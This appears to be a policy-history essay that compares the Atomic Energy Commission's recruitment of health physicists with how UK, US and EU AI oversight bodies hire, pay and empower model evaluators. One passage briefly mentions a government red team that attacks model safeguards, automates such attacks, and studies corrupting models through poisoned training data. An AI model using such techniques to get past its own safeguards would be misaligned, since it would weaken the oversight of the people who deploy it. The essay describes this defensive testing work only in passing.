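Although the program created a safety profession, only six of the 661 former fellows who had jobs in 1971, less than 1 percent, worked for the AEC, the agency that regulated nuclear power. Some of the 260 in other government jobs may have regulated radiation for states, as Harris did, but the survey did not separate state agencies from federal ones.

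In the 1950s most health physicists probably worked for the organizations whose radiation they measured. Eleven of the thirteen members of the society's 1956–57 board came from the AEC, its laboratories or projects it sponsored. It is less clear whether this was still true in 1971. About 23 percent of employed fellows were in industry, but a health physicist at a contractor's laboratory might have been counted under industry, government or a university.

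A health physicist who worked for a plant's operator could find a leak long before an inspector arrived. But the people who received the warning also paid for the repairs and controlled the health physicist's salary. Unlike the AEC's reactor reviewers, these health physicists had no separate agency to support them if a manager ignored their advice.

### Standing among other scientists

Early health physicists had low status. Kathren and Tarr report that some received "snubs and rebuffs" from scientists who considered the work semi-professional at best. The federal civil service classified them as specialized industrial hygienists, which added to their worries about identity. These slights help explain why the founders wanted their own society even though several existing ones were willing to have them.

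The profession then built many of the institutions that older sciences already had. Its journal first appeared in June 1958. In 1959 the society formally established a certification board, which planned to certify 100 exceptionally qualified people by selection and everyone else by written examination. Many members objected to the plan or to its speed. Fifteen candidates took the first examination in June 1960. They averaged 58.7 percent, and the board certified thirteen of them.

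Candidates whose graduate training was funded by the AEC were more likely to be certified. According to a 1970 study quoted by ORAU, the board had certified 85 percent of these candidates whose cases it had decided, compared with about 52 percent of those who had at least a year of graduate school with other funding. Better courses may explain the difference, but the AEC had also picked its fellows from a large pool of applicants.

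The society had more than 1,000 members by early 1958 and nearly 3,000 by 1966. Its first permanent board came almost entirely from the AEC and its projects, but seven members of the 1973–74 board were academics. Health physics had clearly gained a place in universities, though there is no good evidence that health physicists ever reached equal standing with physicists.

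## How AI oversight bodies recruit, compared with the Atomic Energy Commission

Governments that want to check powerful AI models need people who understand them, much as the AEC needed people who understood reactors. Britain, the United States and the European Union have each set up a body for this checking. The British and American bodies use some of the AEC's recruiting methods, including special hiring rules and higher pay for technical posts, but they compete for staff with private companies that own the technology and pay far more.

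### What the three bodies can do

The UK AI Security Institute tests the most capable AI models and the safeguards companies build into them. It has no direct regulatory powers, but *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, credits it with influence across government. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

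Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026. The new name uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. The center belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to the bureau that Edward Condon directed when Congress attacked his loyalty. It tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Its official mission, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The center therefore combines evaluation with promotion, as the AEC did, but it does not issue licenses.

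The US government has blocked AI models, but the center did not make the decision. An executive order of June 2, 2026, quoted by the think tank Center for American Progress, disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. Later that month, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two models from the AI company Anthropic. The think tank argues that this and other steps amount to licensing in practice. According to Transformer, the center seems to have tested the technology days before the government acted, but its findings had little influence on the outcome, which depended on a struggle among senior officials and business leaders. The AEC's regulatory staff had more power by 1964, when they opposed the reactor at Bodega Bay and the company did not get its permit.

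The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal powers. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the Commission can demand information from companies that provide general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers.

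### Special hiring rules and limited money

CAISI, the American center, has bypassed part of the ordinary hiring process, as the AEC did under the 1946 Act. In an advertisement for technical staff, it used a "direct-hire authority" for occupations in which NIST has "a severe shortage of candidates." Everyone who meets the minimum requirements goes to the selecting official without rating or ranking. Applicants qualify on experience alone, so a doctorate by itself does not qualify them. The table compares these terms with those in NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, a notice from December 2025, and the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, an advertisement for researchers who attack models' safeguards to find their weaknesses.

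| | AEC, about 1950 | US center, 2025–26 | UK institute, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring rules | Exempt from the competitive civil service | Direct hire for shortage occupations | Civil service posts outside the usual pay framework for digital specialists |
| Veterans' preference | Yes | No, under direct hire | Not applicable |
| Pay for technical staff | Could exceed the civil service scale | $120,579 to $195,200 for a research scientist | Mostly £65,000 to £145,000 |
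| Security and nationality | FBI investigation for access to secret data | US citizenship | Background checks; open in some cases to any nationality |

The British pay system closely resembles the AEC's exception for "certain scientific and technical positions." The institute adds a technical allowance to a modest base salary. At the top level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, so the allowance makes up nearly half of the salary. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97 percent applies only to the base.

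Neither government pays close to what the companies do. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the top of federal pay scales at around $250,000, a fraction of what industry pays "even to median AI talent." Someone already working in the field may therefore have to take a large pay cut to join an oversight body.

The American posts can also be less secure. New employees may have to serve a one-year trial, after which they lose their jobs unless they receive written certification that keeping them "advances the public interest." An AEC employee facing discharge in the early 1950s could learn the reasons, reply and appeal.

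The center has little money to spend on people. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Transformer counts about $15 million for 2026 because it includes part of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. It puts the British budget at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply that the British institute has roughly $80 million to $90 million. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff.

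Even if the center spent all $10 million on salaries at the top of the advertised range, it could pay only 51 people, with nothing left for computers, benefits or offices. By September 30, 2026, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed all six of the center's teams as "not hiring at this time." The page gives no reason. The center might lack money or might have decided to stop growing, so the closed vacancies don't show how many researchers would accept a job there. The AEC's regulatory staff had a similar problem after 1967, when federal hiring limits did more to keep it small than any known shortage of willing engineers.

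### Company alumni, guests and independent experts

The British institute recruits from the industry it tests. Its advertisement says recruits will work with people who have worked at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and may collaborate with outside teams from Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute also takes people on secondment, meaning they work there while another organization employs them. C. Rogers McCullough's leave from Monsanto in 1956 served a similar purpose.

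The American center has several routes for people who do not want an ordinary federal job. In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offered guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profit organizations. One team also takes part in the National Research Council's associateship program. These associateships generally go to people who already have research training, unlike the AEC's health physics fellowships, which trained beginners.

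Employees in posts like the technical one the center advertised must file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and then every year. The agency can use these forms to spot conflicts of interest, which the AEC largely left its advisers to report.

The EU has gone further with its part-time experts. The AI Act provides for a scientific panel that advises the AI Office and can alert it to serious risks from particular models. Later rules from the European Commission allow the panel up to 60 members, and the Commission can also appoint members to evaluate models. Members must be independent of every AI provider and publicly declare their interests. A comparable rule in 1948 would have excluded most of the people who knew how reactors worked, including several members of Edward Teller's panel.

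Such a rule is easier to apply to AI because university researchers can study some capable models without working for their developers. In 2026 the American center assessed GLM-5.2, a model that its Chinese developer had released for download. No physicist in 1948 could have obtained a high-flux reactor that way. But the most advanced models are usually still available only inside companies when evaluators most need to see them, and independent professors may have no access to them.

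None of these bodies has an exact equivalent of the GAC. The nearest American parallel may be the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Trump has commissioned the council to write a report on AI risks, a much narrower task than the GAC's.

### Clearance, politics and departures

The AEC applied one broad test to everyone who needed secret data, whereas the British institute varies its checks by post. Every recruit needs a basic check and a criminal record check, and the institute strongly prefers people eligible for a further counter-terrorism check. Another of its advertisements, reposted as IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*, is for a post that requires a higher clearance, for which applicants need at least two years' residence in Britain, and a willingness to undergo still more intensive vetting. Varying the checks spares some recruits investigations that their work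 does not require. Scientists who refused to advise the AEC in the 1950s complained about such unnecessary investigations.

In the best-documented personnel dispute, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April 2026, four days after he became head of the American center. Transformer reports that observers partly blamed the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. If they are right, his experience at a leading AI company both qualified him for the job and contributed to his removal. Any agency that has to hire from industry is vulnerable to this problem. The AEC had a similar problem because the politics of an applicant's friends and relatives could count against someone it had wanted to hire.

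Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left after a few months. A Commerce Department spokesperson told CyberScoop that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would also serve as acting head of the center. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Paul Christiano, the center's head of AI safety and a former OpenAI researcher, left at about the same time. The public accounts do not explain either departure, so neither is good evidence that researchers dislike oversight work.

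The center's place in the government is also less certain now. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. According to the Associated Press, some critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute the center's findings, while others think the move might give the center more prominence and money. At the AEC, Harold Price had direct access to the commissioners, but it helped him only to a limited extent.

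### Research as part of the job

The AEC's regulators had to ask another division for experiments, and they waited years for the most important one. AI evaluators can often run their own experiments. The AI Security Institute says its Misuse Red Team looks for new ways to get past the safeguards on companies' models and builds software to automate such attacks. The team tells the companies what it finds and has published research, including work on how an attacker could corrupt a model by tampering with its training data. Transformer reports that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic released with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, and none from the American center.

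The institute uses research to attract applicants. In its advertisement, it offers early access to several unreleased models, plenty of computing power, opportunities to publish, and "freedom to pursue research bets without product pressure." It also promises direct influence on how governments and companies handle AI. CAISI, the American center, similarly offers "cutting-edge security research" in the advertisement for its Agent Security team. These advertisements show what employers think will appeal to researchers, but they do not establish why anyone joined. A recruit might care more about public service, the location or a particular colleague.

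However, the offer addresses the weakness in Price and Mitchell's argument that regulators needed to work beside builders. The AEC's reviewers had builders as colleagues but little control over safety experiments, whereas the British institute lets its staff run their own experiments. The American center could once make much the same offer, but in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. That makes the job less attractive to a scientist who wants credit for results.

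### What the American bills would change

Proposals in Congress to strengthen AI oversight differ greatly in how much they address staffing. The most generous is a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*, it would authorize $100 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay critical technical experts more than the ordinary federal scale. Of the proposals, this draft comes closest to the AEC's hiring exemption, and it would also authorize money to use that flexibility. The center would also license private organizations to audit AI companies.

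A more modest bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise the center's funding to $20 million, the most House rules allowed. A Senate bill, S. 3952, includes a section on expanding the authority to hire critical technical experts.

A bill can easily lose its staffing provisions, as Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act did. The July version, described in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), would create an under secretary of commerce to license the private auditors and require three sets of rules within 180 days. According to the LessWrong post, this version omitted the earlier draft's $100 million a year and special hiring authority. Trahan has since revised the bill.

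*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model, but independent organizations would do the testing. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. The act's center could also limit how fast companies increased their models' capabilities. Most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

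The SAFE proposal would need the most government experts, since it would not leave the testing to private auditors. The sponsors' statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), emphasizes penalties and emergency powers and does not discuss how the government would find these evaluators. Placing them inside companies would put them next to the builders, as Price and Mitchell wanted, but they would earn federal salaries while working among people who earned several times as much, and the companies could hire away the best of them.

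### The AEC as a model for AI

People who compare AI with nuclear energy often have an institution other than the AEC in mind. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the world might eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites in many countries. The AEC was a national agency that both built and oversaw nuclear technology. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a national Department of Artificial Intelligence, along with a ban on superintelligence. Congress, by contrast, told the AEC to encourage nuclear power.

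According to Transformer, some members of Congress have considered moving the center to the Department of Energy, which inherited the AEC's weapons laboratories. This would be the closest thing to reviving the AEC. Supporters of the move note that the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which could conflict with safety, while the Energy Department has national security expertise. But the Energy Department also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so the move might replace one conflict between promotion and safety with another, as the AEC's own history suggests.

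The most important difference between the two cases is that the AEC owned the reactors and the fuel. It paid most of the experts, directly or through contractors, and had some control over contractors' pay. It could also withhold fuel from a reactor it thought unsafe. AI evaluators today usually need a company's permission to test an unreleased model, and the company can offer them more pay than the government can.

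Secrecy also helped the AEC recruit, because in 1947 a physicist who was curious about the best weapons research had to enter the government's program. An AI researcher with the same curiosity can join the company that makes the model. The British institute's early access to models may attract people who do not want to work for a company, but that access is not exclusive, as the AEC's was.

The Trump administration is now moving some of the recruiting outside government. Hashim and colleagues report that the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors. Private auditors can pay more than a federal agency, which may help them find qualified people. But they will depend on fees from the companies they audit, whereas the government paid the AEC's reviewers.
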